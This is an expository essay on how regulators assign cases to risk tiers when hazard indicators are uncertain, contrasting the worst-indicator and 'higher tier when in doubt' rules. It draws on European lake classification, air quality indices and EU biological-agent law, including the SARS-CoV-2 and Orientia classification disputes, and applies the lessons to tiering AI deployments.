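# Assigning AI deployments to risk tiers when hazard indicators are uncertain

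## What risk tiers are and how two cautious rules assign them

A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories that a regulator or company uses to sort hazardous things, each with a fixed set of safeguards or duties. Laboratories that handle microorganisms work at one of four levels of containment. American law puts medical devices in class I, II or III. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to high-risk uses, and some AI developers have committed to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability.

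Whoever assigns a case to a tier rarely has complete evidence. They rely on indicators, which are measured or judged properties such as a test score, the volume of material a laboratory handles, or how freely a piece of software acts on its own. Over-classification means placing a case in a higher tier than its true risk warrants, which costs money, causes delay and prevents some useful work. Under-classification means placing it in too low a tier, which leaves people without protection they need.

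Two cautious rules are common. Under the highest-indicator rule, the worst indicator alone sets the tier. Under the doubt rule, when it is unclear which of two tiers applies, the deployment gets the higher one until evidence justifies the lower. The rules serve different purposes and make different errors, though they are easy to confuse because both push cases into higher tiers. A system can adopt either one without the other.

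### Why tiers, and tiers of what

Regulators have three practical reasons to sort cases into tiers rather than estimate each case's risk as a number and tailor the safeguards to it. First, safeguards come in discrete steps. A laboratory, for example, either has an airlock or doesn't. Second, an exact number would imply more precision than the evidence can support, whereas assigning a tier only requires judging which side of a line the case falls on. Third, the people who must act on the result need something they can remember. The US Air Quality Index, for example, reduces a day's air quality to one of six levels, which AirNow-Tech's *AQI Calculations Overview* lists as running from "good" to "hazardous".

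When a case falls near the line between two tiers, a small measurement error can put it in the wrong one. Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, examined ten Polish lakes, which European law sorts into five classes of ecological health. One of them, Lake Zarybinek, scored 0.39 for floating algae, just below the 0.4 line between "poor" and "moderate". When they simulated new measurements with realistic sampling error, the score fell in the wrong class more than 40% of the time. They suggest such a result might be described as 60% poor and 40% moderate. That describes the evidence fairly, but a duty to clean up a lake can't apply in part.

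Tiers can also differ in what they sort. Hazard is the harm a thing can do, and exposure is how far its use brings people within reach of that harm. A cylinder of chlorine is equally hazardous in a locked store and on a crowded railway platform, but the exposure is much greater on the platform. Laboratory biosafety therefore uses two scales, each from 1 to 4. The risk group ranks how dangerous a microorganism is in itself, and the biosafety level ranks how strictly the laboratory must contain its work.

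AI needs the same separation. A model that is good at finding software flaws has that skill whether it answers questions in a chat window or works as an AI agent with the passwords to a hospital network. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. A model's tier and a deployment's tier therefore describe different things, and a list of indicators that mixes the two needs an explanation of how they combine.

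### The two rules, separately

The Air Quality Index is an everyday example of the highest-indicator rule. Monitors measure several pollutants, and each gets a score relative to its own national standard. *Evaluating the U.S. Air Quality Index as a risk communication tool* explains that only the highest score determines the published index. If ozone scores 120 and fine particles score 80, the day's index is 120. It would still be 120 if fine particles scored 20. The rule is appealing because it is simple and because a low score for one pollutant cannot offset a high score for another.

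An unattended suitcase at an airport illustrates the doubt rule. Almost every such suitcase is harmless, but the police clear the hall and treat it as a bomb until somebody has examined it. There may be only one indicator (a bag with no owner in sight), so there is nothing to combine. The rule settles what to do when the hazard is uncertain, which is to apply the higher tier until evidence supports a lower one. It also implies a downgrade route, meaning a procedure and a standard of evidence for moving something to a lower tier. At the airport, this is an examination by the bomb squad. European law on biological agents has a similar rule, under which the higher of two risk groups applies when there is doubt.

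European water law shows how distinct the two rules can be. The Water Framework Directive, which the EU adopted in 2000, requires member states to rate their lakes, rivers and coastal waters as high, good, moderate, poor or bad. Ecologists measure several "quality elements", such as algae, water plants, invertebrates and fish. Official guidance is to combine the results by "one-out, all-out", which is the same as the highest-indicator rule because the worst element sets the class. This rule doesn't specify what to do when the measurement of an element is itself uncertain. *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification* (Ellis, 2007), a report for the Environment Agency of England and Wales, distinguishes three stances. A fail-safe stance requires the observed quality to be somewhat better than the standard, in case the sample makes the site look better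 than it is. A benefit-of-the-doubt stance allows the observed quality to be somewhat worse than the standard, and a face-value stance ignores sampling error.

Ellis gives an example of a site with two elements. For element A, there is 90% confidence that the true class is poor or better, 20% that it is moderate or better, and 6% that it is good or better. For element B, the figures are 95%, 20% and 3%. The table shows the result of the same worst-element rule under each stance. Ellis gives the benefit-of-the-doubt result, and the other two follow from the same figures.

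| Stance on uncertainty | Element A | Element B | Class of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the doubt: mark down only at 95% confidence | Good | Moderate | Moderate |
| Face value: take the likelier side of each line | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Fail-safe: grant a class only at 95% confidence | Bad | Poor | Bad |

The same data, combined the same way, yield three different classes depending on how uncertainty is handled. The fail-safe row applies the doubt rule. The British officials whose meeting Ellis records chose the top row. They endorsed one-out, all-out as the precautionary way to combine elements, but in the same discussion they accepted an incautious rule about uncertainty, which gives each element the benefit of the doubt. Their reason was that it is unfair to penalise those who discharge into a river for the regulator's own sampling error.

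A doubt rule can also be used without letting the worst element decide. One of the rules that Moe and colleagues tested averages the elements and applies a doubt rule only to ties, assigning the lake to the worse class when the average falls exactly halfway between two classes.

### False alarms under the highest-indicator rule

Suppose a case is in truth harmless, and that each of k indicators has a probability a of reading high by mistake. A given indicator reads correctly with probability 1 − a. If the mistakes are independent of one another, all k indicators read correctly with probability (1 − a)^k. Under the highest-indicator rule the case stays out of the top tier only if every one of them does, so the probability that it lands there wrongly is

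1 − (1 − a)^k.

When a is 5%, Ellis gives results of 5.0%, 9.8%, 14.3%, 18.5% and 22.6% for one to five indicators. Some schemes for AI agents score a dozen indicators.

When dangerous cases are rare, even these percentages fill the top tier mostly with harmless cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are dangerous and, generously, that the indicators catch all 20. With one indicator, 49 of the 980 harmless cases are also placed in the top tier, so 29% of the tier is dangerous. With three indicators, about 140 harmless cases are placed there, and the dangerous share falls to one in eight.

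The formula rests on two assumptions, and either can be wrong. One is that a site sits exactly on the threshold for every element, which is the case Ellis's 5% describes. A site well on the safe side triggers the alarm less often, and Ellis reasonably asks how many sites are likely to be exactly borderline. The figures therefore overstate the problem for most harmless cases.

The 14.3% false-alarm rate for three indicators also assumes that they are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that a fault makes either all of them read high or none, the rate is 5%, the same as for one indicator. Real sets of indicators usually fall between these extremes. If a shared fault drives all three readings in half of the cases, and they err separately in the other half, the rate is about 9.6%. Three tests of an AI model that all rely on the same flawed grading program would be close to perfectly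 correlated.

Taking the maximum produces more false alarms when the indicators' errors are independent than when they are correlated, but it can also miss fewer real dangers. Suppose a case is dangerous and each indicator misses the danger with probability b. If the danger should show in all three indicators and their errors are independent, the maximum misses it only when all three fail, which has probability b³. For b = 20%, that is 0.8%. With perfectly correlated errors, the probability is 20%, because the second and third readings repeat the first. If the danger shows in only one of the three indicators, the other two add false alarms and give almost no protection against misses.

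Statisticians usually make each test harder to trip as the number of tests grows. With five indicators, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% requires about 99% confidence in each before it counts as high. Ellis describes this correction and reports an objection from Tony Warn, a policy manager at the Environment Agency, who asked what would stop somebody from adding lots of pristine elements and so weakening the test on the one that is bad. The same worry applies to any system in which the party being assessed helps choose the indicators, as when an AI developer designs its own evaluations. Ellis sees merit in the less elegant approach of naming two or three carefully selected indicators in advance, applying the ordinary 95% criterion to each, and accepting an overall false-alarm rate of 10 or 15%.

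Another option, pooling, suits indicators that all bear on the same underlying fact. It turns each confidence level into a standard score, adds the scores, divides the sum by the square root of the number of scores, and converts the result back to a confidence level. In Ellis's example, four elements give 51%, 85%, 92% and 90% confidence that a lake is moderate or better. None of them reaches 95%, but pooled they give 97%. For two of five real lakes in the report, pooling produced a class one step better than one-out, all-out did. The meeting agreed on a rule it called "Cake's Law", which requires the method for combining evidence to be fixed before anyone sees the data, so that nobody can choose whichever method gives the more welcome answer.

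### What the maximum cannot register

Taking the maximum can also understate risk, even when the measurements have no noise, because it ignores combined effects. Suppose three pollutants each stand at 60% of their limit and their effects on the lungs add up. The combined burden is 180% of what one pollutant at its limit would cause, but the maximum is only 60%. If one pollutant stands at 110% of its limit and the others are absent, the burden is much smaller, but the index passes the line.

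*A Multi-Pollutant Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) Based on Short-Term Respiratory Effects*, a study of Stockholm, criticizes the standard air-quality index because it is set by one pollutant and does not capture the cumulative effect of the rest. It describes a Canadian alternative that adds up the risks of death associated with short-term exposure to the different pollutants. Adding the risks is also a guess about how harms combine. *A New Combined Air Quality and Heat Index in Relation to Mortality*, a study of Monterrey, Mexico, tested three families of index for combined heat and air pollution, which used the higher of the two, their sum, or their product.

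The product matters for AI because many harms need several conditions at once. An agent with moderate skill at breaking into computers, moderate freedom to act unsupervised and moderate access to outside systems may be more dangerous than any of the three scores suggests. If each score falls just short of its threshold, the highest-indicator rule leaves the agent in the lower tier. That rule can also assign too high a tier, even when the measurements are accurate. Where harm requires both hazard and exposure, a very capable model with no access to anything does little damage, but its high score on one indicator still puts it in a higher tier.

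No method of combining indicators, whether by maximum, sum or product, helps with a hazard that none of them measures. The Air Quality Index covers a short list of common pollutants, so a chlorine leak from a factory would not change it. It also leaves out the direct danger of heat to the body, which the Monterrey indices try to cover. The only defence is a better list of indicators, or a doubt rule broad enough to assign the higher tier when nobody has checked for a hazard.

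### Measured errors in European waters

Ecologists have tested the highest-indicator rule more thoroughly than most, because a lake classed below "good" needs restoration and a wrong class therefore costs money. Moe and colleagues took measurements of five elements in their ten lakes and, for each element in each lake, drew 10,000 simulated resamples at one, two and three times the estimated sampling error. They classified every resample under four rules: the worst element, the worst element after dropping the least reliable one, a plain average, and an average that gave the least reliable element less weight.

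The overall rate of misclassification did not differ significantly between the rules, but the direction of the errors did. The worst-element rule made more errors on the strict side than the averages (the study calls these "underclassification" because it ranks lakes by health, not risk), and plain averaging made more on the lenient side. As the sampling error grew, misclassification rose significantly under the two worst-element rules but did not change significantly under the averages. This is the effect that the false-alarm formula describes, seen in real data. The maximum of several noisy readings tends to rise as the noise grows, so more doubt produces stricter classes even where nobody has adopted a doubt rule.

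Moe and colleagues' study is limited because it scored each rule against the class that the same rule gave to the original measurements. Nobody knows a lake's true class. Loga and Wierzchołowska-Dziedzic (2017), in *Probability of misclassifying biological elements in surface waters*, also treated the measured class as the true one. Such simulations show how stable a rule is under noise, but they cannot show whether the class it originally assigned was wrong. The closest thing to an outside check is a comparison from Estonia, cited by Moe and colleagues, in which one-out, all-out classed the two largest lakes as moderate while experts judged that they should be good, though the experts' judgment is also a matter of opinion.

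The effect of the choice of rule on the lakes is clearer. Under the worst-element rule, all ten needed restoration. Averaging raised two from moderate to good. Lake Kiełpińskie had two elements in moderate condition, and averaging would have exempted it from clean-up. Whether that avoids a false alarm or neglects a damaged ecosystem depends on whether one thinks a lake can be healthy with two elements in only moderate condition, which simulations can't settle.

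Using simulated and monitoring data, Caroni and colleagues (2013), in *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters*, found the rule's results acceptable when the elements reflected different pressures on the water and measurement uncertainty was not high. Adding more elements was especially problematic when they all addressed the same pressure. This is consistent with the point about correlation, because the formula concerns correlation between errors, and indicators that move together can still have separate errors. Four measurements of one pressure, each with its own sampling error, give four chances to be wrong about a single fact, so they should be pooled.

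The errors also cluster around particular boundaries between ratings. *The problem of water body status misclassification* estimated, for three Polish regions, how likely each water body's rating was to be wrong. In the Lubelskie region, 52% of the "good" ratings were more likely wrong than right. Ratings of "bad" had at most a 10% chance of error in all three regions, and "poor" ratings were mostly reliable in two of them. The duty to restore a water body begins at the line between good and moderate, so the ratings were least reliable where the most money was at stake.

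Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson (2026), in *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems*, argue that the one-out, all-out rule needs replacing, partly because a lake that fails on one element can get the same class as a lake that fails on nearly all, so years of improvement may not change its rating. They cite Borja and Rodriguez (2010), in *Problems associated with the 'one-out, all-out' principle, when using multiple ecosystem components*, on the cost of unnecessary measures. They also acknowledge that the rule exists to stop partial improvements from masking a critical fault. Moe and colleagues, who had seen the error rates, declined to recommend any single rule.

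### How much doubt justifies the higher tier

The doubt rule, as usually worded, does not specify how much doubt is enough. A simple calculation of expected loss can. Let p be the probability that a case truly belongs in the higher tier, C the cost of over-classification and L the cost of under-classification. Choosing the higher tier turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Choosing the lower tier has an expected loss of pL. The higher tier is the better choice when (1 − p)C is less than pL, which rearranges to

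p > C/(C + L).

If an unnecessary safeguard counts as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 50, a deployment moves to the higher tier when its chance of being dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%.

The three stances on water quality can be read as judgements about how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. Face value sets the cut-off at 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. A fail-safe stance at 95% confidence escalates whenever the probability that the lake is bad exceeds 5%, which treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Benefit of the doubt at 95% reverses the ratio, treating a needless clean-up as 19 times as bad as a neglected lake. (This reading is loose, since a confidence level is not strictly a probability that the lake is bad.) Few regulators seem likely to defend that last ratio if asked about it directly, but the criterion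 commits them to something like it.

With a low cut-off of 2%, about 49 in 50 cases right at the cut-off are harmless, but the formula still puts them in the top tier. A top tier full of harmless cases therefore doesn't prove that the rule has failed. It may be what a sensible regulator would expect when missing a hazardous case would do serious harm.

One clean test result may not be enough to move a case back down to a lower tier. Suppose a case starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous and passes a test that catches 80% of dangerous cases and clears 95% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the remaining probability of danger is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 2.3%, which is still above the cut-off. A second clean result from an equally good test with independent errors lowers the probability to 0.5%, which is below the cut-off. If both tests miss the same dangerous cases,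 the second clean result does not lower the probability any further.

The cut-off depends on the ratio of L to C, which the formula does not supply. At a ratio of 50 the cut-off is 2%, while at 1,000 it is 0.1%, a level of assurance that few tests of any kind can provide. Somebody who regards the possible harm as practically unlimited will send every case to the top tier, so the tiers will no longer distinguish between cases. Many disputes about whether a case is uncertain enough to escalate may actually be about this ratio, which the parties could debate openly if they wrote it down.

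The formula also leaves out the value of running a test before choosing a tier, which is often possible. A perfect test is worth up to the smaller of the two expected losses. With C = 1 and L = 50, that is 0.98 at the cut-off, but only 0.05 for a case with a 0.1% chance of danger, so testing should focus on the cases nearest the cut-off. If a case sits in the higher tier only while the test runs, the loss from caution is just the loss from a delay, which may be much smaller than C. This requires a downgrade process that works in practice, because the provisional tier becomes permanent if nobody is responsible for running the test.

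The formula also treats C as fixed, as if each case stood alone, but inspectors have limited time, and every harmless case in the top tier takes up hours they could spend on a dangerous one. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, inspectors might be able to examine only 80. With one indicator, the top tier held 69 cases, so they could examine all of them, including the 20 dangerous ones. With three indicators, it holds 160, and if they pick at random, they reach about half of the dangerous cases. In this example the more cautious system protects people less, even though it puts every dangerous case in the right tier.

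A developer or factory owner who wants to stay out of the top tier has reason to split a project into smaller parts, argue about weights, or leave an awkward indicator unmeasured. Moe and colleagues warn that weights are open to manipulation, and that people are likely to stop monitoring an element that the classification routinely excludes. Participants at the British meeting recognised that a modest monitoring programme might be unable to show with high confidence that a site was below standard, however bad it was. A polluter who gets the benefit of the doubt therefore gains from poor data. The doubt rule reverses this incentive by making the party that wants the lower tier produce the evidence, but only if the rule counts a missing measurement as doubt. If it counts a missing measurement as a low reading, the easiest way into the lower tier is still not to measure.

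## European law on biological agents: the higher group when in doubt

Article 18(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/54/EC* (2000) requires that an organism that does not clearly fit one of the four risk groups be placed in the highest group that might apply. The directive covers anyone who may be exposed to dangerous microorganisms at work, from virologists to sewage workers, and has been law for a quarter of a century. The rule has settled less than its wording suggests. In its most public test, the European Commission chose the lower group, and the best-documented complaint of over-classification concerns a bacterium that the law provides no quick way to reclassify into a lower group.

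### Four groups and four levels

Group 1 holds microorganisms that are unlikely to cause human disease. Four criteria separate the other three groups.

| Criterion | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in humans | Can cause disease | Can cause severe disease | Causes severe disease |
| Hazard to workers | Possible | Can be serious | Serious |
| Spread to the community | Unlikely | Possible | High risk possible |
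| Prevention or treatment | Usually available | Usually available | Usually unavailable |

Under Article 16, deliberate work with a group 2, 3 or 4 organism may take place only in a laboratory of at least the matching containment level, the European term for a biosafety level. *Commission Directive (EU) 2019/1833* (2019) sets out what the levels involve. A level 2 laboratory needs no special air filters, while a level 3 laboratory must filter the air it extracts. A level 4 laboratory must filter both incoming and extracted air, keep the room at lower pressure than its surroundings and admit staff through an airlock. Employers have almost no discretion at level 4, but at level 3 the lower pressure is only "recommended", which means that they should provide it unless the risk assessment indicates otherwise.

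Because the group fixes the minimum level, the organism's hazard sets a floor that exposure cannot lower. A researcher who opens one small tube of a group 3 bacterium and another who grows ten litres of it both need level 3. Exposure can only push the requirement up. (Where several organisms are present, Article 3 tells the employer to assess the danger from all of them, so the directive does not let the worst one stand for the rest.)

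### Doubt about the organism, the work and the sample

The directive has different defaults for different kinds of doubt. The last row of the table comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), which governs work with genetically modified microorganisms.

| What is in doubt | Default | Way to a lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk group an organism belongs to (Article 18(3)) | The highest of the possible groups | None stated |
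| How dangerous a planned use is, when no conclusive assessment is possible but the risk may be serious (Article 16(3)) | At least level 3 | None stated, though a conclusive assessment would end the doubt |
| Whether a sample contains a pathogen (Article 16(1)(c)) | At least level 2, and level 3 or 4 if staff know or suspect it is necessary | National guidelines may allow less than level 3 or 4 in certain cases |
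| A virus found in humans that nobody has assessed (Annex III, note 7) | At least group 2 | Proof that it is unlikely to cause disease |
| Which class a modified microorganism's use belongs to (Directive 2009/41/EC, Article 4(4)) | The more stringent measures | Sufficient evidence, with the authority's agreement |

A hospital laboratory testing a feverish patient's blood for infection falls under the third rule. It doesn't plan to grow any organism it finds, so level 2 is enough unless somebody suspects a more dangerous one. A team that wants to culture a newly found organism might fall under the second rule. Only Article 18(3) can put an organism in group 4 because its classification is unclear, since the defaults for unassessed viruses and inconclusive assessments start at group 2 and level 3 respectively.

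Under the third introductory note to Annex III, the directive's list of classified organisms, an organism's absence from the list does not imply that it belongs in group 1, the lowest group. An employer therefore cannot treat an organism as group 1 just because nobody has studied it. For human viruses, the burden of proof falls on the member state that wants the group 1 classification.

Directive 2009/41/EC states the doubt rule more completely. It classifies activities, which it calls contained uses, rather than organisms, so the same microorganism can fall into different classes depending on what a laboratory does with it. Where the class is in doubt, the user must apply the stricter measures unless the user provides enough evidence for less strict ones and the competent authority agrees. The preamble adds that the stricter measures should last until "appropriate data" justify less strict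 ones. The directive sets no separate deadline for a downgrade request, but the authority must decide on any class 3 or 4 activity within 45 days if the premises already have consent for such work, and within 90 days otherwise. Time the authority spends waiting for more information does not count towards these limits.

Reversing a classification made under Article 18(3) is slower because only a legal amendment to Annex III can move a listed organism to another group. Under a note in the annex, the list is to be updated as soon as it falls behind the science. But the consolidated text of 24 June 2020, which the EU's legal database gives as the current version, lists only two amendments since 2000, the first in 2019. An organism that the original list placed in too high a group could have waited 19 years for a correction.

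### Ways to relax containment without changing the group

Annex III allows some relief for certain group 3 organisms, which it marks with a double asterisk because they do not normally infect people through the air. Member states may decide that some level 3 measures are unnecessary for these organisms, given the work and the quantity involved. HIV, the hepatitis B virus, the rabies virus and the typhoid bacterium all carry the mark. This exception corrects a weakness of a single ranking, which does not separate how deadly an organism is from how it spreads. Filters on extracted air, for example, do little to prevent infection from a needle.

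A second provision covers attenuated (weakened) strains and strains that have lost known virulence genes. Subject to a risk assessment, these strains do not need the containment that the parent strain requires. The annex gives vaccine strains as the example.

An organism with an asterisk stays in group 3, so the employer still has that group's other duties, such as keeping a list of exposed workers for at least ten years. The list can also recommend stricter containment while leaving an organism in a low group. It puts simian immunodeficiency virus in group 2, with a footnote that says there is no evidence that other retroviruses of monkeys and apes cause human disease but recommends containment level 3 for work with them as a precaution.

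### SARS-CoV-2 and the rule's hardest test

According to the Brussels news service Agence Europe, national experts unanimously proposed in April 2020 to put SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in group 3 with the SARS and MERS viruses, and the committee that advises on updates to the directive agreed on 14 May. There was no vaccine or effective treatment at the time, which fits group 4 on the fourth criterion.

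The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wanted the virus in group 4. Its deputy general secretary, Per Hilmersson (2020), cited Article 18(3) in *Call to Action*, a letter to members of the European Parliament. He argued that the virus belonged in group 4 if it was unclear which group fitted, and also if "only a partial element" of the group 4 definition applied. Only the first conclusion follows from the article's wording, since the second would add a highest-indicator rule to the doubt rule.

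ETUC's *Classification of the SARS CoV2 (the Covid-19 virus)* (2020), the note attached to the letter, assessed the virus against each criterion in turn. It accepted that severity could point to group 3, since most infections were mild, but objected that with a very large number of infections, the fifth that were severe would still affect a great many people. It put both hazard to workers and risk of spread firmly in group 4. It found the word "usually" in the treatment criterion ambiguous and noted that no vaccine existed.

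Stefan Olsson, a director in the Commission's employment department, defended the classification before a parliamentary committee, according to Agence Europe's *For European Commission, classifying Covid-19 as a group 4 biological agent*. He argued that Ebola reliably causes severe disease, whereas SARS-CoV-2 causes mild illness in the vast majority of cases and so only "can cause" severe disease. A Commission spokeswoman told reporters that no criterion had more weight than the others, according to Portfolio's *Coronavirus no longer high threat to workers* (2020). On this view, the experts weighed four criteria together, one of which was the absence of a treatment.

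Olsson's other reason was that only about 50 laboratories in the world, very few of them in Europe, could handle a group 4 agent, and the higher group might have serious consequences for vaccine development. He said that this had been part of the assessment. ETUC had insisted in its note that classification must not depend on how difficult or costly a risk is to manage. The text supports this, since none of the four criteria mentions laboratory capacity.

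The unions had the better reading of the law. The European Commission's *Commission Directive (EU) 2020/739* (2020) put the virus in group 3 even though it said that no vaccine or effective treatment was available. It mentioned the number of vaccine candidates, but these were not yet available vaccines. If the criteria point to different groups and experts must weigh them, the classification is hard to call clear. The directive doesn't define "clearly", though, and the Commission could reply that a unanimous panel had no doubt.

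The Commission's choice is easier to defend as policy. The harm from over-classification, C in the earlier formula, was unusually high if it meant restricting vaccine research to a few dozen buildings during a pandemic, and a sensible decision would take that into account. Article 18(3) makes no allowance for C, so it was considered as part of judging whether there was any doubt to resolve. This is a poor way to include it, because outsiders cannot see how much it counted. Hilmersson complained that neither the Parliament nor the advisory committee on safety at work knew who the experts were or what criteria they had used.

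ETUC proposed the more open route of putting the virus in group 4 and granting exceptions for essential work. It argued that the containment annex was already flexible enough. That was optimistic, since ETUC itself had noted that the flexible word "recommended" applies almost entirely to level 3. Testing might have continued anyway, because a footnote in the Commission's directive allows diagnostic work at level 2 if it does not grow the virus, and the footnote relies on Article 16(1)(c), which is not limited to group 3. Group 4 would mainly have hindered research that required growing the virus.

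Outside laboratories, the choice between groups 3 and 4 mattered less than either side's rhetoric implied. Olsson described the differences between the groups as minor except in laboratories. ETUC cited around 31,000 infected health professionals in Spain and blamed the lack of effective protective equipment, but a higher classification in Annex III would not have supplied that equipment. The Parliament's employment committee rejected an objection to group 3 by 35 votes to 5, with 15 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Employment MEPs reach consensus with Commission on workers' health and safety* explains that some groups had withdrawn their support for the objection after the Commission promised to encourage written safety instructions for all exposed workers, which Article 10 already requires for anyone handling a group 4 agent.

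The Commission had also agreed to review the classification if new evidence made it necessary, but Annex III still lists the virus in group 3. In Britain, the sixth edition of *The Approved List of biological agents* moved the virus down to Hazard Group 2 and polioviruses 1 and 3 up to group 3. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health, which had advised group 3 in 2020, issued new guidance in December 2024, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). An EU expert panel advised in January 2025 that the virus no longer poses a life-threatening risk with significant mortality for the general population. The European Commission's *Advice on SARS-CoV-2 on request from the Medical Device Coordination Group* (2025) applies that finding to the regulation of test kits.

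### *Orientia* and the case for moving down

*Orientia tsutsugamushi* is the bacterium that causes scrub typhus, a serious fever common in the Asia-Pacific region. Mite larvae transmit it to people, but it does not spread from person to person, and the antibiotics doxycycline and azithromycin work against it. The EU list puts it in group 3 without an asterisk, so a laboratory that grows it needs all the level 3 containment measures, including filters that HIV researchers may not need.

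Blacksell, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections*, searched the literature for cases of scrub typhus caught at work. They found 25 between 1931 and 2000. Eight people died (32%), all before antibiotics were available. For murine typhus, which a related bacterium causes, they found 35 reports and no deaths. The most dangerous activities involved infected animals, which exposed people through inhaled aerosols, bites and accidental self-injection.

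A year later, Blacksell, Robinson and colleagues (2019) argued in *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* that every country should move *Orientia* to group 2. They pointed out that nobody had reported a laboratory infection for nearly 20 years, and suspected that it was in group 3 because of its association with more dangerous relatives, two of which the United States once listed as potential biological weapons. Under their proposal, most work would take place in a safety cabinet at level 2. Level 3 would remain available for large volumes, high concentrations and procedures that release bacteria into the air.

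The infection counts don't support the proposal well enough, partly because they have no denominator. If n person-years of work produce no infections, the upper 95% confidence limit on the yearly rate per person is about 3/n, but the 2019 paper doesn't give n. Twenty years without a reported infection are stronger evidence of low risk if five thousand people worked with the bacterium than if ten did. Several countries also required level 3 for growing it during that period, so the absence of infections may partly reflect the containment that the proposal would remove. Laboratories may not have reported every case either. In *Investment in biosafety and biosecurity*, Blacksell, WHO staff and others later called for systematic reporting of laboratory accidents.

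The criteria are also mixed. Blacksell and colleagues stress that antibiotics work, but the EU definitions of groups 2 and 3 both assume that treatment is usually available, so effective treatment does not distinguish them. The lack of spread between people favours group 2, while the severity of the disease before antibiotics favours group 3. Because the criteria are split, Article 18(3) seems to require group 3. The criteria were also split for SARS-CoV-2, yet the Commission chose the lower group. That is difficult to reconcile with keeping *Orientia* in the higher one, unless the difference is that a pandemic made the drawbacks of caution visible.

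A more flexible scheme still needs a rule for cases of doubt. The 2019 paper defines low-risk work as up to 100 ml of culture and medium-risk work as up to 500 ml, both at no more than a million bacteria per ml. High-risk work is more than 500 ml at more than a million per ml. A 50 ml culture at ten million per ml fits none of these definitions, so someone has to decide whether to put it in a higher or lower category.

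No authority appears to have accepted the proposal. *Gaps and inconsistencies in the current knowledge and implementation of biosafety*, a 2024 review from the same research group, still describes group 2 as a proposal by experts and finds that jurisdictions treat the bacterium inconsistently. It repeats the complaint that regulators based the rules for *Orientia* on those for its relatives without evidence that the organisms are alike.

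### What national lists disagree about

Comparing Europe's list with others gives a rough idea of how much these groups depend on judgement. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) compares the EU's list with those of the US National Institutes of Health and China. Most organisms had equivalent positions in all three, but there were exceptions. The eastern equine encephalitis virus was in group 2 in the United States, group 3 in the EU and the most dangerous group in China. Anthrax was in group 2 on the American list and group 3 on the European one. The American list placed the Kyasanur Forest disease virus higher than the European one did, in group 4 rather than group 3.

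Even the definitions conflict. The World Health Organization (WHO) described group 3 organisms as ones that do not ordinarily spread between people, while the EU definition allows for a risk of spread. Tian and Zheng observe that tuberculosis would not belong in group 3 under the WHO's wording, although the American and European lists both put it there. China numbers its groups in reverse, so its group 1 is the most dangerous.

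Counting these disagreements doesn't show which list is wrong. Europe is stricter than the United States on anthrax and more lenient on Kyasanur Forest disease, so the comparison doesn't suggest that Europe is uniformly more cautious. Some differences may be legitimate, since an escaped virus adds less danger in a country where it already circulates. A list can also place an agent in too low a group, as happened with the H2N2 influenza samples that laboratories received in 2005.

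### The WHO's turn towards local assessment

The most influential criticism of fixed groups came from people who write the international guidance. In *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues (2018) explained how the WHO planned to revise its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, which is the standard in many countries with few rules of their own. They mainly objected that people had come to treat the risk group and the biosafety level as the same number. Laboratories therefore handled group 3 agents at level 3, whatever the procedure, and skipped the risk assessment. Under the European directive, the level that matches the group is the legal minimum.

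Kojima and colleagues argued that the habit was expensive. High-containment laboratories need complex ventilation and waste systems and engineers to maintain them, and poorer countries often cannot run them without donors. Money spent on one such laboratory may leave ordinary laboratories less safe. They also cited a review of recent laboratory infections that attributed most to human factors, such as misused protective equipment, poor training, missing procedures and inadequate risk assessment, and few to engineering failures.

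That finding describes the infections that still occur in today's laboratories, many of which already have engineered controls. If the filters and cabinets work, the remaining accidents will mostly come from human error, so the count is little guide to what would happen without the filters. Some of the equipment is also there to protect the neighbours when somebody inside makes a mistake. The review supports spending more on training, but it isn't evidence that containment is useless. Kojima and colleagues claim only that they know of no evidence that complex facilities make routine diagnosis and small-scale research safer.

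The evidence that over-classification does harm is mostly expert judgement. Kojima and colleagues write that handling certain pathogens only in high containment "might have contributed" to an unnecessary spread of costly laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues think it "likely" that the level 3 requirement held back research and vaccines for scrub typhus. Neither paper counts abandoned projects or compares spending with and without the rule, and the two are not independent, since Blacksell is an author of both. Their claims are plausible and come from people who know the laboratories, but nobody could calculate C from them.

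The fourth edition of the WHO manual, released in 2020, emphasizes risk assessment and laboratories with few resources (Blacksell et al., 2024). It replaces the four levels with three sets of measures: core requirements for most work, heightened control measures where the local assessment shows they are needed, and maximum containment for rare cases. Besides the organism, the assessment considers the procedure, the volume and concentration, staff competence and whether the disease is already common locally. A 2026 method turns such factors into scores.

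### When a fixed group is the safer choice

Kojima and colleagues themselves give the main argument for fixed groups. They explain that earlier editions of the manual were prescriptive because few laboratories regularly carried out local risk assessments. A better manual doesn't provide laboratories with people who can do these assessments. Kojima and colleagues also list inadequate or disregarded risk assessments among the causes of infection, so a system that relies more on them may fail in the laboratories that are already the weakest.

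Local assessment also lets the people who pay for the safeguards help set the risk level, and they have an obvious interest in the result. The 2019 *Orientia* paper proposes that a biosafety professional set the level together with the lead researcher and the laboratory's management, because the safeguards may be expensive. A biosafety officer can more easily defend a number from a national list against an employer's objections than a personal estimate, and an inspector can check the number without repeating the analysis.

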